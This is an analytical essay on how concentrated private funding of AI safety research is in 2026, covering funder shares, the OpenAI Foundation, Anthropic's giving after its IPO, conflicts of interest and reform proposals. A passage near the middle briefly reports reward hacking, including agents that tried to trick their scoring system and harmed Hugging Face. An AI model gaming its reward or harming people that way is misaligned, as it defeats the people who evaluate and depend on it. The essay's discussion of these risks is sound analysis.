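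The table shows the index calculated from Manifund's funder bulletin of 1 November 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also supports animal welfare, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
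| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | 5.4% | 29 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 3.5% | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2.4% | 6 |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | 5.0% together | 7 together |
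| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 100% | About 3,300 |

An index of 3,300 is roughly what three equal funders would produce. In 2025 Coefficient gave 72% of the total and the index was about 5,400, close to the figure for two equal funders. Coefficient's giving more than doubled between the two years, but the total more than tripled, so the field became less dependent on Coefficient.

The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its concentration index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. AI safety funding is above both thresholds. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the guidelines are about companies that might raise their prices, and concentration could begin to harm research at a higher or lower level.

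### Problems with the figures

Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and the 2026 column is mostly plans. Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026, and it had announced three other large grants elsewhere, totaling at least $240 million. The planned billion is also for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to work on other subjects, such as pandemics. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes this year.

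Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this hardly affects the overall picture, which seems right because BlueDot expects to give only $11 million in 2026.

The bulletin's totals leave out governments and AI companies. Adding the budgets of the British and American testing institutes, about $90 million together, would lower the index a little. Adding the companies' spending on their own safety research might lower it much more, but outside researchers can't apply for that money.

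The next table shows how much the result depends on these uncertainties. The last row groups money by donor. It attributes all of Coefficient's money to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which slightly overstates their share, and adds what Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. It also combines Jaan Tallinn's giving through those two funders.

| Assumption about 2026 | Largest share | Index |
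|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures are right | 54% | 3,300 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 62% | 4,200 |
| Only $600 million of Coefficient's billion goes to AI safety | 41% | 2,300 |
| The two government institutes count as funders | 51% | 3,000 |
| Each donor's money counts together | 56% | 3,500 |

The exact index is therefore unreliable, but it stays above 1,800 under all these assumptions. The field would look much less concentrated only if Coefficient gave far less to AI safety than it plans to, or others gave far more.

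### Funders who think alike

Having more funders helps less if they all want the same projects. Suppose five funders each accept one application in five. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject a project is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the project has a 67% chance of finding at least one supporter. If they think exactly alike, its chance is only 20%, because when one funder rejects a project, the others reject it too.

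If five funders consider the same 100 applications and each makes 20 offers, there are 100 offers in all. Independent funders would spread these over about 67 projects. Funders who thought alike would make them all to the same 20, giving those projects more offers than they needed and leaving the other 80 with none. However, foolish or harmful projects also find supporters more easily when funders disagree.

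Real funders fall somewhere between these extremes, and they do not seem fully independent. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. So does JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the six smaller funders. Lowe Lundin heads another of them, the Transformative AI Fund, and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its grants for people changing careers over to BlueDot, an organisation that Coefficient supports.

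The number of people deciding what to fund is also small. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. Zhang's fund expects to give $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time employee.

Shared beliefs may matter more than shared staff. Transformer argues that AI safety would probably not exist in its present form without effective altruism, and that many people who monitor AI companies hold much the same views as many people at Anthropic. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged its concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money and asked new funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

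The funders have different interests. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, Macroscopic supports research on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems, and Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe. Comparing their decisions on the same applications would be a good way to measure how much they agree. This should be possible because Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that closed in August.

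### The OpenAI Foundation

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, but much of the money that may enter the field next is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two existing funders, Tallinn and Macroscopic (then under a different name), invested in Anthropic in 2021. If they kept those shares, some of their present wealth depends on Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI. It had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was its stake in the company, which OpenAI had put at roughly 26%, and the rest was rights to more shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million.

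The OpenAI Foundation's grants are still tiny in comparison. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 community groups that help people with public services, run arts programmes or report local news (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). These grants may be worthwhile, but they do not pay for AI safety research.

"AI resilience" is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes. It is run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and covers biological and computer security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them, and it offers AI safety researchers no way to apply. Because the programme is mostly undisclosed, Manifund's figure of $250 million for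 its giving that year is an estimate.

Across all its programmes, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. It aims to invest more than $1 billion in a year, but it counts approved grant agreements rather than cash paid out. Even paying out the full $1 billion would take only about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). If a study it funded found a serious danger in one of OpenAI's models, it could replace directors who ignored the finding. No other funder of safety research has that power over OpenAI. But the foundation also has the most to lose. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than five times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026.

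### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In March 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer valued these pledges at about $38 billion, using Forbes's estimate that each founder owned roughly 1.8% of Anthropic. The company went public in November, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values it at $1.5 trillion. If the founders still owned the same share, their pledges would now be worth about $150 billion.

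About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. According to Olson, the company contributed three shares for every one that early employees donated. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that matching employee donations cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses.

In October Anthropic added a third source of giving, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of its shares. The board can choose to add up to 2% more each time the share price rises another 50% above the $83 listing price, starting at $124.50. The price must close above each threshold on at least 90 of 120 trading days. Anthropic expects the fund, the pledges and the matching together to direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

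Little of this may reach safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will keep its safety and interpretability work in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its example of what the new fund might pay for is help for workers who lose out because of AI. The fund could still support safety studies with no commercial value, which are the least likely to find a buyer, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

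The fund is not independent either. Anthropic owns it, and Anthropic's board decides where the money goes until it approves other arrangements. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other three are elected by a vote in which the founders have a 50.1% majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the listing, says that the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. That offers some protection, but the directors they choose also have to run Anthropic, and could find it awkward to pay for research that embarrassed it.

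The listing itself gave charities almost nothing. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the nearly $120 billion raised, for general purposes such as computing, while existing shareholders who sold received about $2 billion. The listing mainly affected philanthropy by creating a public market for the shares, which should make it easier for founders and staff to turn their pledges into money. Before this, they had to wait for special sales, such as one in February that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

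Anthropic's founders may be slow to give. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects the founders to keep their word eventually.

### When scrutiny depends on share prices

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith that this would equal the spending of four or five Gates Foundations but still be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

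If only 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match all the funding Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. The effect on concentration would depend on who chose the grants. If many small donors each chose their own, the index would fall from 3,300 to about 800. If they all gave through Coefficient, it would rise to about 6,000. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, according to Smith, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

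In both cases, the new money would come from shares in two companies that safety researchers need to examine. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations, so a crash would reduce funding for scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

Anthropic's new fund received about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price. According to Zinner, the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading, which made the fund's holding worth about $75 billion. The $5 billion gain is about 2.7 times the expected total funding for AI safety in 2026. It could disappear just as quickly, since the shares had been back near the offer price earlier that day.

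TNW's argument is more a warning about the future than a description of the present, since over half of this year's expected money comes through Coefficient, which depends mainly on a Facebook fortune. A crash in AI shares might also do less damage than one would expect. If they halved, 5% of the new giving would come to about $925 million a year, still well above the field's total in 2025. The damage would be worst if research groups had already hired staff expecting the higher figure to last. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and diversifying.

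Share prices could also affect which findings donors want to hear, even if the donors plan to keep none of the money. Suppose an Anthropic employee has promised $10 million in shares to a charity that distributes bed nets, and an evaluator then publishes an accurate report that reduces the share price by 10%. The charity will get $1 million less, so the employee could wish the report had not been published.

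Transformer expects Anthropic employees' donations to favour groups whose work makes the company look responsible, with little going to groups that want to halt AI development. Employees wouldn't need to be cynical for this to happen. People who thought Anthropic was doing serious harm would probably not work there, so its staff are likely to favour research that fits a more hopeful view of the company.

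### Rules about AI money

Funders and research groups have begun to set rules about financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. The aim is to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy separate from any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

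The rule prevents Coefficient from profiting directly, but Coefficient may still benefit when the shares rise. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it was giving $212 million to the same malaria charity. If the charity's AI shares did very well, Coefficient might be able to give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. The rule, as Manifund describes it, covers companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, but not Moskovitz's personal fortune. Still, the rule is much better than keeping the shares, because a charity that buys bed nets has no say in which AI research gets funded.

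Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funds, so it is less exposed than most funders to one person's change of mind. But its donor rule excludes Anthropic's staff, who are likely to be among the field's biggest new donors. The rule doesn't seem to exclude an outside investor with a large holding in an AI company, who might have more to lose from an unfavorable finding than a junior engineer would.

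Research groups vary even more. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses personal donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees.

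Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on its latest safety policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review it. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still rely on donations from shareholders to pay its staff.

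## Is concentrated private funding bad for AI safety research?

The argument against concentrated private funding has five steps:

1. A few private donors pay for most of the AI safety research done outside AI companies.
2. These donors have financial interests or strong beliefs that bear on what the research might find.
3. Such interests and beliefs affect what researchers study and what the public hears, even if the donors never interfere.
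4. Nothing else in the field corrects for this.
5. Published findings will therefore lean in a predictable direction.

Funding for AI safety research can be concentrated even with hundreds of smaller funders, such as Manifund, which lets independent "regrantors" make their own decisions, sometimes within days. The number of funders matters less than what would happen if the largest one left. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposes this as the real test of concentration, and thinks many groups would find nobody to replace Coefficient Giving as their main funder. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges an interest in rich donors spreading their money more widely, since he advises them and runs his own fund.

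The donors have interests and beliefs that bear on the findings. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and both pay for research because they take the danger from AI seriously. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objects in an interview in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) that a donor's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but even a donor who correctly believes that AI is dangerous may pay for too few studies that could show a particular danger to be small, and then nobody would find out which of his fears were exaggerated.

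Holman and Bruner's heart-drug case shows that funding can bias a field without any interference. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to Anthropic ("Moloch" is a nickname for a trap that nobody designed). Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some went to work at AI companies, where their shares made them rich. They now plan to give money to organisations that examine those companies, often on the advice of people with similar backgrounds. Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business will therefore tend to grow faster than groups that want to stop it.

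The essay considers a field captured once its dependence on a funder weakens its ability to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if no such finding has come up yet. By that definition, a community that is just paying for what it believes in could still be captured. This makes the claim hard to disprove, because groups might agree with their donors simply because the donors are right. The essay's predictions are more useful. If the worry is justified, within five years Anthropic shares should provide more than 40% of non-profit AI safety funding, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The essay accepts that it would be wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and research led to binding limits on Anthropic. Over half the money currently comes from outside the industry, if a fortune made at Facebook counts as outside.

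METR refuses AI companies' money and OpenAI's evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, so *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, goes too far in saying that AI safety has none of the safeguards that drug research has, such as required disclosures and independent review boards. A better reason to think that something might correct donors' bias is that companies have the opposite one. If donors exaggerate dangers and companies play them down, a reader who hears both might end up near the truth. This works in a courtroom, where both sides argue about the same events, but it works less well if neither side studies a subject at all.

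Events can also correct researchers' mistakes, but only slowly in this field. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms donors fear may appear only in the future, so funders get little feedback on whether their strategy is working. Nor can they count averted AI catastrophes the way a charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that his colleagues' predictions about AI are now coming true. This provides some feedback, though people remember their successful predictions better than their failed ones.

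Even if the first four claims are true, the direction of the bias may not be predictable. Critics who agree that donors distort the research give three different accounts of which way they distort it.

### Which way would the findings lean?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks donors have funded a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that has made Americans too frightened and distrustful of AI. He relies on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, who by her count have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Sacks also cites a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

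Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that a few donors support many groups, but it does not show that the groups coordinate or that their findings are false. The poll is much weaker evidence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides American philanthropy, and nobody has shown that Americans who heard more from these groups became more afraid. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, we would expect those fears to match the donors' concerns more closely.

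Sacks has a better case about publicity than about research. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make popular content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. But donors can fund alarming videos without affecting the results of experiments.

Other critics think the money makes researchers too gentle with Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that the whole industry needs some form of accountability. But he was enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff spending their money to improve their own industry,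 since they understand it.

Elmore's evidence is thin, because a funder can turn down a campaign group for many reasons, including doubts that the campaign will work. Tallinn's giving also counts against the idea that Anthropic's investors deny its critics funding. Although he invested in Anthropic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants of his money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups that Transformer expects Anthropic's employees to avoid.

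The charges of alarmism and leniency could both be true. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. If they are right, donors would benefit most from findings that AI in general is dangerous but Anthropic is unusually careful. Researchers with different funders could test this by assessing several companies' models, with and without being told which company made each. If those with ties to Anthropic rated its models more favourably only when they knew who made them, that would support both groups of critics.

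A third group of critics thinks that private funders prioritise the risk of human extinction over harms that are happening now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had directed to AI safety research. The Politico report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The report raised the possibility that these fellows were crowding out other worries about AI.

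A large grant total doesn't by itself show crowding out, because if Moskovitz hadn't funded AI safety, he might have bought more bed nets rather than paid for research on biased hiring software. Coefficient Giving also argues that AI safety is still a small cause. For comparison, in its October 2025 appeal for more funders, it put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023. The fellows are better evidence of crowding out, because a senator's staff have limited time, whereas funding for one kind of research need not reduce funding for another.

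Donors' beliefs have also affected what counts as a safety problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects several of the field's technical problems to thought experiments about superintelligence that effective altruists took seriously. One of these problems is reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Reward hacking also shows why future harms are hard to separate from present ones. It once sounded speculative, but agents trying to trick their scoring system have since attacked and harmed the company Hugging Face.

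The field's preference for technical methods may have other causes. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did. They might have felt the same way whoever paid them. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that donors influence which topics researchers study, but much less evidence that donors make them exaggerate or soften their findings.

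### The case for private donors

Defenders of private funding argue that donors paid for AI safety research when nobody else would, that they move faster than governments, and that an unpopular idea needs only one willing donor to get started.

The history supports the first claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential work on extreme risks from AI. Campos and Schiff describe how the field began with modest sums from a small group of private donors. Berger remembers that when his organisation took up the subject about ten years ago, people found it "really weird". He thinks philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them. *The case for independent AI safety funding* reports that industrial laboratories later adopted methods that non-profits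 and universities had explored first.

Donors often provide money faster than governments, as AI Forge's slow start suggests, but applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund also waited a long time in 2026.

The claim about one willing donor is true, but it supports having many independent donors. When one donor provides most of the money, an idea that donor dislikes may be left without a funder. Good Ventures' decision not to fund research on digital minds had this effect for over a year.

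#### Did the donors know something, or were they lucky?

Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". But he said this after AI had become important, when it is easy to forget the other strange causes rich people supported when those bets were made. Berger has compared such giving to venture capital, in which perhaps 1% of bets produce nearly all the value. A donor with no special insight who makes 100 grants, each with a 1% chance of great success, has a 63% chance of at least one such success, and could then convincingly attribute it to foresight.

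Donors also helped create OpenAI, one of the companies that safety researchers now worry about. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) recounts that OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and received some $137 million from donors over the next four years, about a third of it from Elon Musk. Donors were again funding something strange that few others would, since many investors were then wary of AI. The charitable mission also helped OpenAI recruit, as nine of the first ten researchers it approached accepted, for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid them. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that it could raise money from investors.

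Someone else might have built the same systems a little later, so we can't simply subtract OpenAI from philanthropy's achievements. But a willingness to fund neglected ideas doesn't guarantee that the ideas are safe. We can still say that donors filled a gap, because that depends only on who was paying at the time, but the claim that they had unusually good judgement is much less secure.

### Same researchers, different funder

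Suppose we could keep the same researchers and the same budget but replace the funder. Which published findings would change?

Suppose a research group does 20 studies a year, each with an even chance of finding a serious problem, whoever pays. It could have one of three funders. The first fears that people will lose control of AI, and the second cares most about harms to today's users. The third is an AI company that chooses the same subjects as the first but blocks publication of half the unwelcome results.

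| Funder | Studies of loss of control | Studies of present harms | Problems found | Problems published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor who fears loss of control | 16 | 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 10 |
| Donor who cares about present harms | 4 | 16 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 10 |
| AI company | 16 | 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 5 |

Replacing one donor with the other wouldn't make any finding false. But a reader who only counted the problems would conclude from the first donor's studies that loss of control is four times as serious as present harms, and the opposite from the second donor's. The reader could correct this mistake by asking how many studies of each kind the group had done. Asking this about the company's studies wouldn't help, because nobody outside the company would know about the five missing results.

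If a chatbot company had paid for the research on warm, empathetic chatbots, the models would have made the same additional mistakes, but such a company would have had little reason to commission the work. Changing the funder would probably have mattered less in the Hugging Face investigation. Ryan Greenblatt and his colleagues would still have seen only what OpenAI allowed if a government had paid them. With OpenAI's funding, they might have written the same report, but fewer people would have believed it.

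Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs comes closest to a real version of this experiment. Most of the gap she found came from selective publication, which suggests that a funder with a product to sell and some control over publication distorts findings more than a donor who only prefers certain subjects.

The thought experiment probably understates the effect of changing funders, because in practice a new funder would not keep the same researchers. The first donor would hire researchers who already worried about losing control of AI, and those researchers would train students who shared that worry. After ten years the two donors might be supporting groups that used different methods and rarely read each other's papers.

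### Reich and Berger on philanthropy and democracy

Even if a donor improved research, it might be wrong for one rich person to have so much influence over a public question. Berger debated this on 9 July 2026 with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who wrote *Just Giving*. Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the debate and published it as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, receives funding from Coefficient but says it has full editorial control.

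Reich defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He thinks this is a form of power, and that in a democracy power deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. As an example, he imagined Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while on a treadmill and then launching a trial of the curriculum in the United States. Reich also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he can't turn them into school policy.

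Reich would keep foundations, which he thinks are justified when they pay for long experiments that markets and elected governments won't try because they need quicker results. In his view, a foundation should gather evidence on what works, then ask the public or a legislature to adopt it. He described this as an audition for legitimacy, which puts the donor in the humble position of seeking the government's approval.

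Berger replied that a billionaire's gift is much like anyone else's, because both donors are trying to make the world better as they see it. He found it illiberal to demand a public justification for everything a person does with their own money. He also argued that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them. A malaria vaccine would mostly help people who have no vote in American elections and too little money to interest drug companies. New housing would help people who don't yet live in a city and so can't vote for its council.

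Reich accepted that giving expresses a person's values but asked why this should entitle the donor to tax subsidies, little accountability and a foundation that may last forever. Berger agreed that some of the tax rules favour the rich. On malaria, Reich conceded that his theory was about democratic states and didn't transfer easily to giving abroad. He called humanitarian aid "a worthy Band-Aid" because he thought a lasting solution needs a government that can run it.

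Technical AI safety research fits Reich's justification well. If a donor pays for a new way to test models and a government later adopts it, the public has had a chance to refuse it. Paying for fellows in congressional offices is harder to defend on these terms, because the donor helps shape the views of the people who are supposed to judge the experiment. Reich said that the danger of plutocracy grows as philanthropists try harder to change public policy.

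Berger's malaria argument supports AI safety donors less strongly, because an AI catastrophe would hurt American voters as well as foreigners, so politicians have some reason to prevent it. Donors' best argument is Reich's own point about patience, together with the fact that the public can't vote on a danger that nobody has studied yet.

### Five proposals

Lewars wants more donors of roughly Coefficient's size. If new money could double what Coefficient gives away, he would rather it went to a second, separate organisation, whose staff could decide close cases differently. He acknowledges the drawbacks. New funders would poach experienced staff, make worse grants at first and sometimes fund the same work twice. They could also make harmful grants more likely, because when several funders can act alone, an applicant needs to persuade only the most optimistic one. If each funder has a 10%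 chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent funders will approve it.

Lewars thinks funders can avoid this by comparing notes. That would help, but funders who compare notes on everything may start to think alike, and researchers would lose some of the bargaining power that the scholars David describes got from rival courts. Funders could share warnings about dangerous projects and otherwise decide separately. New donors may also prefer to give through an existing funder. Reich, who is critical of big philanthropy, advised them to consider giving through Coefficient, because he thinks donors usually can't be effective, spend quickly and avoid hiring a large staff at the same time.

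Long grants or endowments without conditions would protect researchers after an unwelcome finding. Clair Patterson survived the loss of industry money partly because he had a university post, and the Howard Hughes investigators had years to change direction. Reich suggested in the debate that donors give large sums to universities or start new ones, though the moderator, Clara Collier, doubted there would be enough students. Coefficient's recent support for Redwood covers two years, which is short compared with a researcher's career, even though AI changes a lot in that time.

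Endowments are expensive. An endowment that pays out 5% a year needs $20 for every dollar it spends annually, so replacing all the AI safety funding that Manifund expects in 2026 would take about $37 billion. Endowments also keep funding organisations that change for the worse. Donors to OpenAI's original non-profit could not be sure it would remain a non-profit, and Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, says funders now ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" A grant of five to seven years, with conditions on the organisation's purpose but not on its findings, would cost less and give some protection against both changes of purpose and funders' influence over research.

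A levy would make AI companies pay whether or not they liked the results. So far their contributions have been voluntary and small compared with their budgets. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, started with an announced $10 million. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta alone spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. A 1% levy on that would have raised $438 million, more than three-quarters of what Manifund's funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

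Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, as AT&T did when telephone bills paid for Bell Labs. That may be fair, but AT&T also kept control of the laboratory and held back the answering machine. AI companies would likely ask for seats on the board that spent the levy, arguing that it was their money, and the board would need the power to refuse them. It would also need to resist the incentive to avoid findings that could slow the industry, since its budget would grow or shrink with the industry.

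A public fund at arm's length from politicians could pay for research that neither companies nor the present donors care about. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to prioritize independent research on technology's effects, and to use disclosures to direct money towards researchers without company ties. This would avoid the problem in Holman and Bruner's model, where public money increased bias by rewarding researchers whom companies had already helped. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes an international body to watch for AI systems that escape human control. Based on interviews with 14 experts, it concludes that steady money from outside the industry would do more for such monitoring than any other structural change, and that philanthropists could pay to start the monitoring now.

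Governments can be as changeable as patrons, though. American grants for studying misinformation totaled $267 million during the Biden administration, and the government has since cut back or ended much of its support for research on social media. An international fund would depend less on any one country's election, but its members might take years to agree on the rules. Philanthropists would still have to pay for urgent work in the meantime.

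None of these four proposals would let a researcher into a company that wanted to keep them out. DuPont could stop Wilhelm Hueper from seeing its dye works, and OpenAI can decide which of its models Transluce may study. A legal right of access would address this. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for one by requiring platforms to share data with researchers, though Bak-Coleman and his colleagues think it is too early to say how well it works. They suggest secure "clean rooms", where approved researchers can analyse data but can't take copies away, and independent boards to decide who gets in. A similar arrangement could let researchers test an unreleased AI model without letting them steal it.

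This kind of access would make leaks more likely, and someone would have to pay for the research. Another proposal is that companies should eventually publish their internal studies, but this could lead them to do fewer. Requiring companies to disclose only which experiments they had run would reduce this risk and still let outsiders know which results were missing.

A right of access could also be of little use if companies decided what it covered. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta will give four laboratories data about its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask what those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers had already found that teenagers who worried about their bodies saw about three times as much content close to eating disorders as other teenagers did. The laboratories will have real data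 and permission to publish, but they won't be able to check that finding.
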